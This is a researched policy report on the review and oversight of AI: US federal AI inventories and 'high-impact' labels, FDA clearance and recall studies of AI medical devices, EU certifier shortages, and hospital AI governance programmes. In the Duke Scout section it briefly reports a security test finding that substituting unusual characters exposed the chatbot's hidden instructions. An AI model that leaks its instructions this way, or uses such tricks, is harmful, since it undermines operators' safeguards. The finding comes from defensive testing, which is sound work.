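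Other changes are harder to judge. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) listed 447 uses for 2025 and called only two of them high-impact. In 2024 it had applied the higher-risk label to four, and none of those has it now, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.' It stands out*. One of the four was meant to help staff with a backlog of reports about the safety of migrant children released from the department's care. In 2024 HHS wrote that the tool would recommend which reports to handle first. In a very similar entry for 2025, it mentioned only extracting information and checking that forms are complete.

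If HHS removed the ranking, the tool became less risky and the new label may be right. But if HHS only changed the description, the tool could still rank a child in danger last. Someone would have to examine the software to find out which happened.

Homeland Security posted its update in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes several ways in which tools left the high-impact group or avoided its requirements:

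- Customs and Border Protection removed the label from an identity tool for travellers, gave no reason, and deleted its earlier answers about safeguards.
- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a tool that reads licence plates back to the pilot stage, though it had been in operation since September 2025. Limited pilots are exempt from the safeguards.
- ICE retired a tool that scored how likely people were to evade immigration officers, which it had used since 2019.

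Retiring a tool may be the best result a review can have, but ICE didn't say why it did so. Deleting answers doesn't prove that the safeguards are gone, but it leaves outsiders with nothing to check. Homeland Security also added the label to an airport screening tool, so the changes were not all in the same direction.

The same update shows that an agency can avoid the questions by misreporting a tool's stage. ICE had been using AI translation in immigration interviews since June 2025, but its January 2026 inventory still listed the tool as not yet deployed.

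### When AI is "a principal basis"

Brookings found 32 uses that had lost their label. More than half lost it because the agency judged that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. The Biden administration's definitions also used the phrase "principal basis", but they presumed that AI was high-risk if it controlled or "significantly influenced" an outcome in certain areas. Under the 2025 memo, that presumption applies only if the AI is a principal basis for a decision.

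In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, gave the fullest defence of a narrow reading of "high-impact" AI. It advised agencies that AI used to write job announcements, evaluate applicants, check files before an offer or measure hiring performance is generally not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data, examines the logic and then adopts the AI's work has supplied a separate justification for the decision. OPM's chief information officer said "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

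This works rather like a categorical exclusion, since OPM has judged several classes of use for the whole government, and it could save a lot of repeated work. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that an AI system that assesses applicants and recommends some of them will probably have a large effect on who gets hired, even if a person makes the decision.

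OPM's argument depends on how much the official reviews. Suppose AI ranks 400 applicants and a manager carefully reads the top 20 files. The manager may have independent reasons for choosing among those 20, but has none for rejecting the other 380. The patent evidence suggests that even a manager who opens every file may have too little time to do more than agree with the ranking.

Officials also apply the test inconsistently. Brookings found that ICE removed the presumption of high impact when a tool's output was not the "principal basis" for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection kept the high-impact label on tools whose output was not the "sole basis". Two Justice Department offices gave different labels to what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend.

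The Small Business Administration (SBA) left a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans out of its AI inventory. Managers said the pilot wasn't high-impact, even though it might flag loans as fraudulent, but an inspector general disagreed, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The Office of Management and Budget's list of high-impact uses supports the inspector general's view because it includes detecting fraud against government services. The SBA has agreed to create a process for identifying high-impact uses.

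Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would be clearer, but it would also cover a tool that only transcribes a job interview. Reviewing the most doubtful cases, the 110 uses that agencies exempted, would take 4,400 hours at 40 hours each, which is less than three reviewers' time for a year.

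Agencies could also measure the AI's influence by taking 200 closed cases, changing the AI's recommendation in half of them, and asking officials who hadn't seen the cases to decide them all. If officials often follow the altered recommendation, the AI is a principal basis for their decisions, regardless of how the agency classified it in the inventory.

### Canada, the UK and the Netherlands

Since 2020, Canada has required departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for many automated decision systems. This questionnaire assigns a system one of four impact levels, with more safeguards required at higher levels. Departments had published only a few dozen assessments by the time the government launched a broader AI register in November 2025.

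The new register covered more than 400 systems at 42 institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). The register includes early experiments and systems no longer in use, and the assessment rule applies only to systems that make or support administrative decisions about people, so the total is not evidence that departments skipped hundreds of assessments.

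The Government of Canada says officials assembled the register from existing sources, including the impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and freedom-of-information requests. Departments then checked the entries. A system that nobody had previously documented or asked about could easily be missing. There is no reliable count of systems in use to check the register against, though Global News reports that an earlier database compiled by the researcher Joanna Redden also contained hundreds. There seems to be no official audit of the register's accuracy yet. The government plans a second version by the end of 2026.

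The UK publishes a record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions or deals directly with the public. It had 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous year, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Tesseract Academy counted 136 records from 73 public bodies as of August 2026.

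The UK had therefore published only about six records by May 2024. A National Audit Office survey the previous autumn had found that 32 of 87 public bodies were already using AI, which means there were at least 32 uses. Some were internal tools that didn't need a record, but the register was clearly growing partly because departments were catching up on recording existing uses. According to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*, officials evaluated in March 2026 how well the records increased public understanding and trust, which is a separate question from whether the records are accurate.

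The Netherlands has the best independent evidence. Its public algorithm register opened in December 2022 and had several hundred entries by late 2024. For *Focus on AI in Central Government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 national government organisations what AI they used or were testing. They reported 433 systems, about 5% of which were in the register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they used.

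The 5% figure shows how badly a public list can undercount. It doesn't measure how many organisations broke the rules, because registration was not a general legal duty and some of the 433 systems were experiments. The register includes simpler algorithms and entries from local councils, so dividing its total by 433 would have made coverage look almost complete.

In 2022 the Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that only three met all its basic requirements. The other six had problems such as weak control over performance, possible bias or poor security. The sample was small and not random, so it can't be used to estimate a national failure rate. Still, the audit found faults that a completed register entry might not have shown.

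### Tracking systems and their mistakes

All these registers rely heavily on self-reporting. After its first audit of the US inventories, GAO recommended that fifteen agencies correct or complete theirs. It later found that several AI tools for building criminal cases were missing from the IRS's inventory. A public list may also be much shorter than the internal one, even when the internal list is accurate. In December 2024, the IRS published 49 uses when its internal list had 107, because the rules allow agencies to withhold sensitive uses and some research.

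The rules on what to list also keep changing. According to GAO, agencies had to include every regression model in 2023 but not in 2024, and under the 2025 memo, simplicity again does not exempt a model. Brookings found that some agencies listed statistical programming languages such as R as uses of AI, occasionally more than once, while others left them out.

Permanent identification numbers would make it easier to track a system whose name or description changes. Several agencies, including HHS and the State Department, left the numbers out of their 2025 inventories. OMB allows this in the public versions, even though it tells agencies never to reuse a number. Requiring agencies to publish the numbers would take almost no extra work, and researchers could then find out what happened to cases like the 144 that Brookings could not match.

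Measuring harm would take more effort. On the 2024 form, OMB asked whether a higher-risk system performed significantly worse for some demographic groups, but it dropped that question for 2025, according to FedScoop. OMB still asks whether people can appeal, but not how many did or how many won. For the benefits tool, an agency could report that 300 claimants asked for a human review and that staff changed the result for 90 of them. These figures would miss people who never realised AI had affected their claim, but they would give the public some evidence of how often the tool was wrong.

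## AI medical devices before and after clearance

The FDA has authorised AI medical devices one at a time since 1995, while most government AI inventories are only a few years old. No other case-by-case review of AI has such a long public record. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 authorisations for devices from 576 manufacturers by the end of 2025.

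| Period | Authorisations | Mean per year | Share in radiology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2015 | 42 | 2 | 35.7% |
| 2016–2019 | 190 | 48 | 62.1% |
| 2020–2022 | 406 | 135 | 85.5% |
| 2023–2025 | 792 | 264 | 77.5% |

The FDA authorised 331 AI medical devices in 2025, up from an average of about 230 a year over the previous two years. Its list had 1,614 entries by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The software vendor IntuitionLabs reports that the list had 1,451 entries at the end of 2025 and that the latest decision on it was dated 29 June 2026. The difference is 163 devices for the first half of 2026, about the same pace as in 2025. Growth in annual authorisations may have paused, but the FDA often adds devices to the list months after clearing them, so the 2026 figure will probably rise.

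These are counts of authorisations, not products. A new version that needs its own authorisation gets its own entry, and the uMR 680 MRI scanner appears twice within ten weeks in 2025. The list is also incomplete. According to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency finds devices mainly by searching for AI-related terms in public summaries. If companies now mention AI more readily than in 2015, the list exaggerates the growth.

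AI devices are still a small part of the FDA's device work. The agency numbers its most common type of application sequentially each year, and the 2024 numbers passed 4,000, so AI devices probably account for less than a tenth of those applications. The growth in AI devices put far less strain on the FDA than it would have put on an office that reviewed only them. The strain was greater on the FDA's radiology reviewers, since 614 of the 792 latest AI authorisations were in their field.

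### How 510(k) clearance works

About 96% of the devices on the list have 510(k) clearance, which allows a company to sell a device because it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate.

Suppose a company has software that flags possible bleeding on brain scans. It picks a rival's cleared bleeding detector as the predicate, the device to compare its own with, and the two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the company must show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and that its product is as safe and effective as the rival's. It might do this by running the software on 500 old scans that radiologists have already labelled. The law does not generally require a trial on patients.

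The FDA checks that the application is complete and then reviews it, usually aiming to decide within 90 days. If reviewers have questions, they can put the application on hold, which pauses the 90-day count until the company answers. Once the FDA clears the software, another company can use it as a predicate.

A device with no predicate can take the De Novo route if its risk is low or moderate. The FDA examines it individually and sets requirements for the new class. Later devices of that type can use the less burdensome 510(k) process, as PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools* explains. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the company must show directly that the device is safe and effective. IntuitionLabs counts 1,553 AI devices with 510(k) clearance, 40 that went through De Novo and 21 with premarket approval.

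510(k) clearance therefore combines per-system and class-based review. A De Novo decision serves as an assessment of the class, but each later device in that class still needs its own application. The FDA can also change the review for a whole class at once. Ridley's *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software* describes how the agency made clearance easier for software that detects breast cancer on mammograms, lung nodules on X-rays and tooth decay.

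Nearly all new AI devices fit an existing class on paper. Of the 184 entries added since Lee and Youn's count, 177 used 510(k) and three used De Novo. In the capacity model, an office could keep up for years longer if its new systems fit existing classes. But some of these devices may fit only loosely. Neurology devices rose from 6 in 2020–2022 to 45 in 2023–2025, and reviewers who have seen many brain scanners may know much less about software that reads brain waves.

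### How a gap in the evidence is passed on

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) argue in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that under 510(k), gaps in evidence pass from one device to the next. Suppose the first bleeding detector was tested only on old scans from two hospitals, and nobody checked whether patients got treatment sooner. The second company shows that its software matches the first on similar scans, and the third shows that its software matches the second. By the tenth device, each application has met the standard, but there is still no evidence that any of the devices helps patients.

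Performance could also decline with each new device. If the first device finds 95% of bleeds and each successor can be two percentage points worse than its predicate, the sixth could find only 85%. The FDA doesn't have a fixed allowance of this kind. A reviewer who looks only at the predicate might still miss a gradual decline that a reviewer who knows the whole class should notice.

New devices can also be cleared on the basis of a faulty predicate. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) notes that the FDA's rules do not stop a company from using a device as a predicate after its maker has voluntarily recalled it. That is reasonable if the recall fixed a loose cable, but not if the algorithm was poor and the new device copies its approach.

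### A proposal to skip later reviews

In October 2025 the AI company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review. According to the American College of Radiology, a manufacturer with at least one cleared device of certain types could launch similar ones without applying for clearance if it monitored them afterwards. The FDA would have moved from reviewing each product to trusting manufacturers whose devices it had cleared before.

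The radiologists' society RSNA objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products as well as small modifications. The FDA refused the request in April 2026, explaining that a company's earlier clearance doesn't show that it will develop its next device properly (Carey, *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*). For one type of detection or diagnosis software, the FDA had first put on hold every application it cleared over several years, each time partly because of deficiencies in the performance testing or its results. Many of these applications came from companies that already had an authorised device of this kind.

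Experienced companies kept submitting inadequate tests, which is some of the best evidence that reviewing each device separately achieves something. The holds don't give a detection rate, though, because a hold may reflect a badly described test rather than a dangerous device, and Carey doesn't report the number of applications.

The petition also argued that radiologists would notice if software became unsafe. The FDA replied that they often can't. If software marks a suspicious spot on a mammogram, the doctor may need a biopsy to find out whether it was a false alarm.

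The exemption would have saved less work than the number of AI devices suggests. Only 27 of the about 200 devices on the FDA's list that were authorised between March and September 2025 have the product codes named in the petition. The April refusal may not be final, since FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) lists another notice about the exemption in September.

### What companies tested

Windecker and colleagues read the public documents for all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. Companies reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them, stated that there was none for 218, and didn't say for 180. Of the 505 studies, 193 used existing data, 41 collected new data without randomising patients, and 12 were randomised trials. The documents did not give the design of the other 259. Fewer than a third of the studies gave separate results for men and women, and fewer than a quarter did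 so by age.

The FDA warns that its public summaries leave out most of the information an application may contain, so its reviewers may have seen studies that a summary doesn't mention. A missing study is therefore weak evidence that the review was superficial, but a hospital choosing between two products has to rely on what is public.

Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for evidence that AI medical devices improve patients' health. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices authorised by early December 2025 to a registered trial. Only three had been tested on outcomes such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial.

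The real numbers are probably somewhat higher, because the search for trials relied on registration numbers in the FDA's summaries. Randomised trials have shown that AI helps doctors find more polyps during colonoscopies, as Lee and Youn mention, but finding polyps does not count as a patient outcome here. Not every device needs an outcome trial. The list includes MRI scanners that use AI to sharpen images, and testing whether sharper images reduce deaths would take an enormous trial. The lack of evidence from outcome trials is more worrying for software that ranks patients by how urgently they need treatment.

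Some hospital AI never goes through 510(k) review. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model as a warning. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. The FDA had not cleared the model, so its failure is evidence of a gap in what the FDA reviews rather than of a poor 510(k) review.

### Which devices companies recalled

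In a medical device recall, the maker corrects or removes a product that breaks the FDA's rules, often because of a defect. Many recalls end with a software update rather than the product's removal. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined the causes of 162 recalls of AI devices. Software design accounted for 42%, compared with 7% of recalls of other 510(k) devices and, in a fairer comparison, 32% of recalls of devices that depend on software. A design fault is usually present at clearance, so a reviewer could in principle find it. For another 23% of the AI recalls, the company was still investigating the cause.

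In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether evidence at clearance predicts recalls, using the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| None | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

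Devices without a study had three times the recall rate of devices with one. This gap is too large to attribute to chance, but the devices differed in other ways. Companies recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of those that were software alone. Regardless of what its maker tested, a scanner has more parts that can fail than a program does.

Ren and colleagues tried to separate these influences with a survival model, which estimates how long devices last before a recall. For a device with a given set of characteristics, the chance of a recall within time *t* of authorisation is

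*F*(*t*) = 1 − exp[−(*t*/*λ*)^*α* × e^*η*].

Here *λ* sets the time scale, *α* determines whether the risk rises or falls as a device ages, and *η* adds up the effects of the device's characteristics. A characteristic that adds *β* to *η* multiplies the risk at every age by e^*β*, the hazard ratio. A hazard ratio of 2 means that, among devices still free of recalls, those with the characteristic are recalled at twice the rate. Like the survival analysis CEQ suggests for unfinished reviews, the model also counts the time that devices without a recall had lasted by the end of August 2024.

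With more than 30 characteristics and only 43 recalled devices, an ordinary model could easily find patterns that are due to chance. Ren and colleagues therefore used a Bayesian model whose starting assumption is that most characteristics have little effect. It pulls weak estimates towards a hazard ratio of 1 and leaves strong ones mostly unchanged.

For devices with no information about whether a study was done, the hazard ratio was 1.39, with a 95% credible interval from 0.84 to 3.52. Given the model and the data, their recall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% lower than that of devices with a study to three and a half times as high. The paper describes this as an association because it used a low threshold, an 80% probability that the ratio is above 1. The evidence is much stronger for combining software with hardware, which had a hazard ratio of 4.45 and an interval from 1.92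 to 10.66.

The model also predicts that a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported safety problems has a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if there was a clinical study, 4.9% if there wasn't, and 5.4% if the documents don't show whether there was one. The predicted rate is about a third higher without a study than with one, whereas the raw rate is three times as high.

The estimated harm from poor testing may have shrunk too much. The model starts from a cautious assumption and also adjusts for safety problems reported after the device went on sale. If poor testing leads to faults, faults to reports, and reports to a recall, then comparing only devices with similar reports hides part of that harm. A second version of the model, using only what was known at clearance, would help settle this.

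### Recalls in the first year

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. It found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all 510(k) devices.

The risk of recall for AI medical devices appears highest in the first year. The share of devices still free of recalls was 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five, so companies recalled about 3.4% of devices in the first year, 1.6% a year over the next two, and 0.9% a year over the two after that. These shares are a better measure of risk than the number of early recalls, which could be high because of rapid growth alone. If most devices are less than two years old, most recalls will involve young devices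 even if the risk never changes with age.

However, only older devices have been on sale long enough to contribute to the later figures, so the same pattern could appear if recent devices were worse than those the FDA cleared in 2018.

Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for specialty, type of company and whether clearance came before or after 2020. They did not adjust for hardware, which was the strongest influence in Ren and colleagues' model, so 2.8 is probably too high. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon. Another possibility is that they make more scanners and have more customers, who find more faults.

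### Did reviews change as the number of devices grew?

No study seems to have tested whether the FDA's reviews of AI devices got worse as the number of devices increased. Testing this would require comparing reviews from different years, but the available research compares devices with each other and mostly pools decades of clearances.

Lee and colleagues included the period of clearance in their recall analysis but did not report its effect, and they warn that devices cleared after 2022 had little time to be recalled. If every device had exactly the risk they estimated, 8.2% of those cleared five years ago would have been recalled by now, but only 3.4% of those cleared one year ago. A simple table of recall rates by year of clearance would therefore make newer devices look much safer, even though their risk was the same.

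Review times are easier to study. Windecker and colleagues recorded when the FDA received each application and when it decided, so someone could calculate the trend for 903 devices from existing data. Individual times vary widely. The application number of SMART PCFD, a radiology program, shows that its maker applied in the first days of January 2025, and the FDA cleared it nearly nine months later, on 29 September. The review of CADDIE, which helps doctors during colonoscopies, seems to have taken about a month.

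An average review time would still be a poor measure of how thorough reviews are. The FDA has promised the companies whose fees help fund it that 510(k) decisions will take 112 days on average, including the time companies spend answering questions. If it meets that target while applications increase, it may have hired more reviewers, received better applications or asked fewer questions. The drug studies found that deadlines can affect when reviewers make decisions, but didn't settle whether those decisions are worse. The number of questions per application would be a better measure, but the FDA doesn't publish it.

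A proper test would link each device's recall record over two years to the number of applications per reviewer in its specialty when its application arrived, the days the FDA spent on it, and the evidence behind it. Researchers would then compare devices of the same type, with and without hardware, from busy and quiet periods. The FDA would have to supply the staffing figures. February 2025 could be useful to study because the agency suddenly dismissed some recently hired device reviewers and soon asked many of them to return. The introduction of AI tools for FDA staff later that year would complicate any comparison with 2026.

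Even this test could miss a moderate decline. Suppose companies recall 5% of devices within two years, roughly what Lee and colleagues' figures imply. The FDA authorised 406 AI devices in 2020–2022 and about 460 in 2023–2024. With groups of that size, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the recall rate to 10%. For the same chance of detecting a rise to 7.5%, they would need nearly 1,500 devices in each group, about as many as the FDA has authorised in total.

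Recalls are also an imperfect sign of faults. A company can fix software with an ordinary update that it never labels a recall, and nobody will discover the faults in a device that no hospital uses. A faster test would be to have independent experts score the evidence in 100 applications from 2019 and 100 from 2025 in the same way, without knowing which year each came from.

### Europe's shortage of certifiers

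In Europe, private companies called notified bodies certify medical devices, and manufacturers pay them. A law passed in 2017 gave these companies much more work. Under the old rules, the makers of most diagnostic software could declare for themselves that it met the requirements. The new law moved most of that software into risk classes that require certification by a notified body. It also required more clinical evidence and new certificates for devices already on sale.

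The new European law also made device certifiers qualify again under stricter standards, partly in response to a scandal over faulty French breast implants. Europe had around 80 certifiers in the early 2010s. By the start of 2023, only 36 had qualified under the new law.

When the European Commission proposed extending the deadlines in January 2023, it reported that more than 21,000 old certificates were due to expire between January 2023 and May 2024. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications for new certificates, and the certifiers had issued 1,990. At that rate they would have issued about 7,000 by May 2024, a third of what was needed. In a 2022 industry survey, certification typically took 13 to 18 months.

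This was the kind of overload Naito's model describes, except that lawmakers caused it by increasing the hours per review and cutting the number of reviewers at the same time. They responded by extending the deadlines. Manufacturers that applied by May 2024 can keep selling their older devices until the end of 2027 if the risk is high, or the end of 2028 if it is lower. Hospitals avoided a sudden shortage of equipment, but many devices will have been sold for more than a decade after the law passed without the stricter review it required.

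The number of certifiers has since recovered to about 50. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a broader reform, which needs the agreement of the European Parliament and national governments. It would end the rule that certificates expire after five years at most, put some software in lower risk classes, and reduce the overlap with the AI Act. Removing the expiry date would avoid many repeat reviews, but it would also remove the point at which a certifier must re-examine a device. The same kind of required review led the US Army Corps of Engineers to narrow its wetland permit.

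It isn't clear whether the stricter European reviews catch more faults than 510(k) does. Ren and colleagues searched safety notices from 18 European countries and found 179 about 39 of their 903 devices, but they had drawn those devices from the American list. Europe has no public list of the AI devices its certifiers have approved, as Windecker and colleagues note, so researchers can't calculate a European recall rate to compare with the American one.

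## Surveys and case reports from organisations that review AI

FDA clearance doesn't settle whether a hospital should use a device, and some hospital software never goes to the FDA. Many American hospitals therefore review AI themselves. Researchers have proposed dozens of frameworks for this, but *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) notes that data from working programmes are still rare. Stanford and Duke have each published useful accounts, though these were written by staff who built or ran the programmes.

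### From intake to monitoring at Stanford

Stanford Health Care calls its review a FURM assessment, short for "fair, useful and reliable models". *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes the first six assessments. One was of a model that identifies patients who may have peripheral arterial disease, a narrowing of the arteries, so that doctors can refer them to a specialist clinic.

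The people proposing a tool meet the data science team to learn what the review involves, and then give an intake interview. Stage 1 covers whether the tool is worth having. Staff map the steps from the model's score to the referral and simulate them with realistic staffing limits, since an accurate score doesn't help patients if the clinic has no appointments. Financial analysts estimate the costs, and ethicists interview developers, doctors and patient representatives. The sponsors of the arterial tool wanted to catch missed cases among women and non-white patients, but Stanford's data suggested that most of the patients it screened would be white.

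A committee of executives meets monthly to decide which proposals advance. In Stage 2, staff plan how to connect the model to the hospital's systems and find someone to take responsibility for the budget. Stage 3 begins with a "silent" trial, in which the model scores real patients but doctors don't see the results. If the scores look right, the model goes live under a monitoring plan. The plan can include a minimum level of performance, below which staff must retrain the model.

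In 2024 the team had enough staff to complete one stage of one assessment a month. It used Little's law, under which the average number of jobs in progress equals the completion rate multiplied by the average time per job. With two assessments under way and one finished each month, each takes two months.

The team hoped to see three to five tools a year through to deployment, which looks ambitious. If one proposal in three advances, as in the first six, and each one that advances needs all three stages, twelve stages a year would allow about seven proposals and two or three deployments. Five deployments would take 25 stages.

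Most of the stated reasons for refusal were financial, so the refusals are weak evidence of how many faults the review finds. A tool for spotting heart attacks was refused because it would help only about 150 patients a year, and one for cancer patients because it required too many nurses. Connecting a single model to a hospital's work can cost more than $200,000, so it makes sense to drop weak proposals early.

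Callahan and colleagues wrote that every proposed AI system needed an assessment, but they had already done a shorter one, covering only ethics, for a tool that drafts replies to patients. Stanford also sorts requests before assessing them. Dr. Shah said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Stanford wields a 'FURM' test on AI* that software that transcribes a Zoom meeting doesn't need a FURM assessment. Becker's Hospital Review's *Who gets to say, 'yes,' to AI at UCI Health?* reports that the University of California's hospital system in Irvine puts every proposal through the same process. That rule is harder to evade, but reviewers will have to spend time on meeting software as the number of tools grows.

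### Tools with too many uses to test

In September 2025, Stanford gave about 7,000 clinicians access to ChatEHR, a chatbot that answers questions about a patient's medical record. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, sorted the questions from the first three months into 849 groups of tasks. They concluded that no set of tests before launch could anticipate them all.

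For a fixed task, such as finding patients who may be eligible for hospice care, Stanford staff build a set of cases with known answers and rerun it whenever the underlying model changes. For open conversation, they tested summaries before launch and have since checked a sample of sessions.

The sample covered 10% of conversations and included 719 summaries. On average, each summary contained 2.33 claims that the patient's record did not support, and half had at least two. A pilot had found a similar rate, 2.49, before executives approved the launch. The problem remained after the review had measured it, and Stanford relied on training to make doctors check the answers.

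User ratings were more favourable. About 5% of users rated any answers, and roughly two-thirds of their ratings were positive. Some of the errors may not have mattered to users, but a doctor who asks for a summary to avoid reading the record is unlikely to notice every mistake in the summary. A hospital that relied on complaints would probably miss many of these errors.

Duke's search tool, Scout, handles one request at a time about one patient's record and attaches a citation to each claim. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, report that Duke's security office reviewed Scout from January until 3 April 2026. The compliance office and the committee that oversees clinical algorithms approved it on 27 April. Security testers failed to extract one patient's data through another's record. But they found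 that substituting unusual characters in a request exposed more of Scout's hidden instructions than its makers intended, and that nobody could independently verify its logs. Duke fixed both problems before opening Scout to the whole health system in July.

That is good evidence that a review can find real faults. But Duke kept giving more staff access to Scout while the review was under way. These staff joined through a research study that required consent and training, much as OMB lets agencies run limited pilots before completing their safeguards. By the end of 2025 the first phase had enrolled 213 people, and 867 had used Scout before the July launch. Another 1,768 started using it in the 29 days after the launch.

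Users wrote 46,485 different prompts in eleven months and saved 752 of them for reuse. Duke would need about 19 reviewers for a year to give each saved prompt a 40-hour review. Testing common tasks and checking samples of the rest is far more practical, but the samples have to be large. An earlier manual check of 187 of Scout's claims found no fabrications, but the true fabrication rate could still be as high as about 1.6%.

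### What hospitals report about their queues

Elion's *New Report Finds Health Systems Overwhelmed by AI Demand* (2025) draws on interviews with leaders of more than 20 prominent American health systems and a survey of their review committees. Each month, most health systems received four to six new AI proposals, while half made fewer than three final decisions. Proposals outnumbered decisions by nearly three to two. At that ratio, a committee receiving five proposals a month would have about 20 waiting after a year, as many as it decides in six months.

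More than three-quarters of the systems had no more than two full-time staff running the programme. Two people working 1,600 hours a year each could still spend about 53 hours on each of 60 proposals, more than the ten-reviewer office allows, though they also have other duties, such as monitoring tools already in use. Staff time may not be the only bottleneck, because two-thirds of the systems involved at least 15 people in the work, and it is hard to get that many busy people to agree quickly.

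Elion sells help with vetting medical technology, so it benefits if hospitals feel overwhelmed. Its announcement gives no response rate, and the leading health systems it surveyed may receive more proposals than most hospitals do.

The Healthcare Financial Management Association surveyed a larger sample of 233 health systems in the second quarter of 2025. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance* reports that 88% used AI and 17% had both a mature governance structure and a complete AI strategy. Only half of the systems with mature programmes said they had enough resources to put AI tools in place, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*. A larger sample doesn't correct for bias in who chose to answer. If systems with both a mature structure and a complete strategy were twice as likely to respond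 as the others, their true share would be about 9%.

Black Book Research, another market research firm, asked hospitals how confident they were that their AI records could withstand an audit. HIT Consultant (2025) gives the answers by size:

| Hospitals in the system | Median share of 2026 budget for AI governance and safety | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 2.3% | 15% | 54% |
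| 3–9 | 4.5% | 21% | 43% |
| 10 or more, or academic | 6.8% | 34% | 28% |

Only 22% of respondents said they could produce a complete audit trail within 30 days, according to Advisory Board (2025). The most common obstacle was poor documentation from vendors (41%), which hiring more reviewers wouldn't fix, followed by incomplete tracking of data and model versions (37%) and confusion over which department was responsible (33%).

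Smaller inquiries in 2026 found similar weaknesses. UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026) reports gaps in validation and testing environments, based on a survey of just over two dozen health system leaders. According to Digital Health Insights (2026), participants at a July meeting of about 50 executives, academics and sponsors described reviews before launch as nearly universal but had much less to report about checks eighteen months later. Shortages occur outside rich countries too. In *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*, ten heads of ethics committee offices in Tanzania describe backlogs and procedures that don't mention AI, though their committees review research proposals rather than tools in use.

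In all these surveys, people describe their own organisations. A manager who reports too few staff may be right, but may also want a bigger budget. Managers also can't report faults that the reviewers missed, or chatbots that staff use without permission. Dutch auditors found that nearly all the AI systems in central government were missing from the public register, which a survey of the register's managers might not have revealed.

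Surveying workers helps measure unapproved AI use. In a 2025 report, the University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, and almost half of the employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke company policy. The true share could be higher, since people tend to under-report breaking rules. But much of this use may be harmless, and the figure doesn't show how many employees used unapproved tools because the official review was slow.

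### How companies turn review into paperwork

Selbst, who defends impact assessments, also explains how companies can reduce them to a formality. Suppose a law requires a property company to assess whether its tenant-screening tool is unfair, without defining "unfair". The legal department writes a twelve-question form that staff can complete in an afternoon. Managers then judge staff by whether they complete it on time, and the tool's vendor starts supplying ready-made answers. If most companies do the same, regulators and judges may come to accept the completed form as proof of compliance.

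Selbst takes this account from the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied American laws against discrimination at work. Employers responded to vague duties by creating equal-opportunity offices and complaint procedures. Over time, judges began to treat their existence as evidence of fair treatment, whether or not they worked. Selbst expects something similar to make AI assessments less effective at improving designs, but thinks regulators could still learn from the documents.

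Later evidence mostly supports the pessimistic half of this argument. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers to publish a bias audit if they use certain automated hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 audits. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool influences hiring enough for the law to apply, so a missing audit doesn't prove a violation. But the regulator still has very few documents to learn from, which is also a problem for Selbst's more hopeful prediction.

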